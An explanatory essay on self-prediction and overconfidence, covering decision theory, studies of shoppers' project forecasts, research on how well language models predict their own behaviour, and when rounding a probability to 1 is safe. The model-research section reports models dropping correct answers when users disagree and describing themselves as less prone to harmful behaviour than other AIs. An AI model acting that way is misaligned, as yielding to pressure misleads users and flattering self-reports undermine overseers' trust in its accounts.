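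Isaacs and Levinstein argue that a decision theory can use facts about an agent that the agent doesn't know. In their example, Jane has a credence of ½ that it will rain, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not ½ and costs her $1 if it is. She estimates that the bet is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents, so she should take it according to ordinary decision theory, even though her credence is in fact ½ and she is bound to lose $1.

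They propose "self-confident" theories, which evaluate each act on the supposition that the agent's credences, utilities and available acts are what they actually are. Under such a theory, Jane refuses the bet. She would even pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $1 if her credences are what they are, however unsure of them she feels. The supposition is never false, because the theory starts from her actual credences rather than her opinion of them.

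So an agent can act as though it were certain about itself, and always be right, without having credence 1. This doesn't help Jane predict what she will do, since she can't look up the credences that the theory uses. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their theories are sometimes hard to follow for this reason, but point out that any decision theory is sometimes hard to follow for an agent with imperfect self-knowledge.

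### How often people are right about themselves

In 1990 Lee Ross and his colleagues published two sets of experiments, one with Robert Vallone as first author and the other with David Dunning. Participants predicted what they and other people would do, and said how confident they were. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that they made more than 10,000 judgements in total and were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

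Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, found a similar gap among people who had already started to act on their plans. They stopped 211 shoppers who were leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project. Each shopper gave the probability of finishing the project within 30 days, where 100% meant certain. The researchers later asked 130 of them whether they had finished. These shoppers had given an average probability of 92%, but only 75% had finished. Of the 87 who had said 100%, 74 (85%) had finished.

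The question encouraged shoppers to round to the nearest 10%, so "100%" might have meant anything above 95%. Even so, no more than about four of the 87 should have failed, and 13 did. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors heavily, the average penalty would be 0.42 if all 87 had a credence of 0.85. At 0.99 it would be 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 from treating every project as a coin toss. At 0.999999 it would be about 2.1, and at exactly 1 it would be infinite.

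In a telephone survey, Poon and colleagues asked people about household projects and leisure activities that they hoped to complete within three months but hadn't yet started. Participants predicted a 67% chance of success on average, and 31% succeeded. Those aged 40 and over were no better at predicting than younger ones. In both studies, participants who first rated possible obstacles and competing demands were not significantly less optimistic. Poon and colleagues conclude that people do consider obstacles but give too much weight to how strongly they intend to act. The shoppers who gave their intention the highest possible rating predicted, on average, a 97% chance of finishing, and 79% of them finished.

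These figures don't show how often people are wrong about a choice they are about to make. Finishing a fence takes many decisions over several weeks, and a project can fail because of rain or weakness of will. The results also depend on participants' own reports of whether they finished. People seem to use "100%" too freely about most things, including themselves. Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect* describes studies from 1977 in which students who were 100% certain of their answers were wrong about one time in five.

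A shopper who accepts that this record applies to them can't coherently remain certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the general argument. Suppose someone is more than 99% confident of finishing a project and knows that they are, but also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that they are this confident and will fail. Since they have no doubt about being this confident, they must think there is more than a 5% chance that they will fail. That makes them less than 95% confident of finishing, which contradicts their being more than 99% confident.

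The argument rules out combining confidence with self-doubt but doesn't settle which to give up. A shopper might decide that the record doesn't apply to them. The shoppers with the strongest intentions had the most reason to think this, but about a fifth of them didn't finish.

### How well language models predict themselves

Researchers can test a language model's self-predictions more thoroughly than a person's because they can put the model in the same situation many times. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with 12 models and nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, for questions in various subjects. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers scored how well the predictions tracked the models' behaviour, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match in pattern.

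When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour scored 0.04. When they were given the exact test questions, they scored 0.24. They scored about the same, 0.28, when the researchers asked what AI agents in general would do. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, at 0.53. The models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves.

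Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The training improved some of the models' self-predictions, but it also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before training. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. A model could reproduce its record perfectly and still be wrong about its behaviour after training.

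Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a question would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Yet when asked, both predicted that the addition would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 put a 92% chance on its code using certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. If 92% had been correct, a result that low would occur in about one in 5,000 sets of five samples. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common failures are. Across the whole benchmark, current models predicted their own behavior with some skill, but far from perfectly.

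Other tests suggest that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. In *Me, Myself, and $\pi$*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a particular word in the answer they were about to give, without reasoning first. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. In a test closer to decision-making, the researchers gave models ethical dilemmas with two options, recorded what the models chose after reasoning, and then asked them to predict that choice immediately. Across all the tasks, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them.

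Naphade and colleagues may disagree with Blandfort and Pawar partly because the models had to predict different things. Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about one response to one prompt, which the model may already have begun to compute when it makes the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many situations, and they suggest that no single run of a model contains such a rate. Even a model that knows itself better than any outsider does may not know itself well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models predicted which of two equally suitable rules they would use, and did only slightly better than chance.

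### When to round up

A flawless record of predictions supports less confidence than it might seem to. If an agent's predictions fail at a rate q, the chance of n correct predictions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 3 in 10,000, the agent still has about a 5% chance of getting 10,000 in a row right. Ten thousand successes therefore support a credence of around 0.9997, and supporting 0.999999 in the same way would take about three million. An agent with a shorter record needs another basis for such high confidence, such as a proof of what its code does together with measured fault rates for its hardware.

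An agent can justifiably be almost certain of its choice when one option is far better than the others, it has finished a short calculation, it will act at once, and its prediction doesn't affect the choice. An agent about to take a $10 bill that lies in plain view beside a $5 bill meets all these conditions. The shoppers had strong intentions, but a month passed before the researchers checked.

Whether such an agent can safely treat 0.999999 as 1 depends on what it does with the number. If a failure has probability ε and would cause a loss L, ignoring it loses εL on average. Suppose the embarrassment of taking the wrong bill at a sandwich counter is as bad as losing $20. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of it then loses the equivalent of 0.002 cents on average, which is less than the effort of thinking about it. A program that makes ten million such choices a day will average ten failures,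 and its operator needs to plan for them. Someone staking a house on the outcome also needs to know whether the chance of failure is one in a million or one in a thousand.

Rounding a probability up to 1 is also safer in a plan than in memory. A person who treats the ten as certain while ordering lunch can doubt it again when they find a five in their hand, but a program that stores its credence as 1 and updates by conditioning can't lower it. A program can end up storing 1 by accident, because the common 32-bit floating-point format rounds 0.99999999 to exactly 1. The programmer can avoid this by storing the chance of failure instead, since the same format can hold a number very close to 0.00000001.
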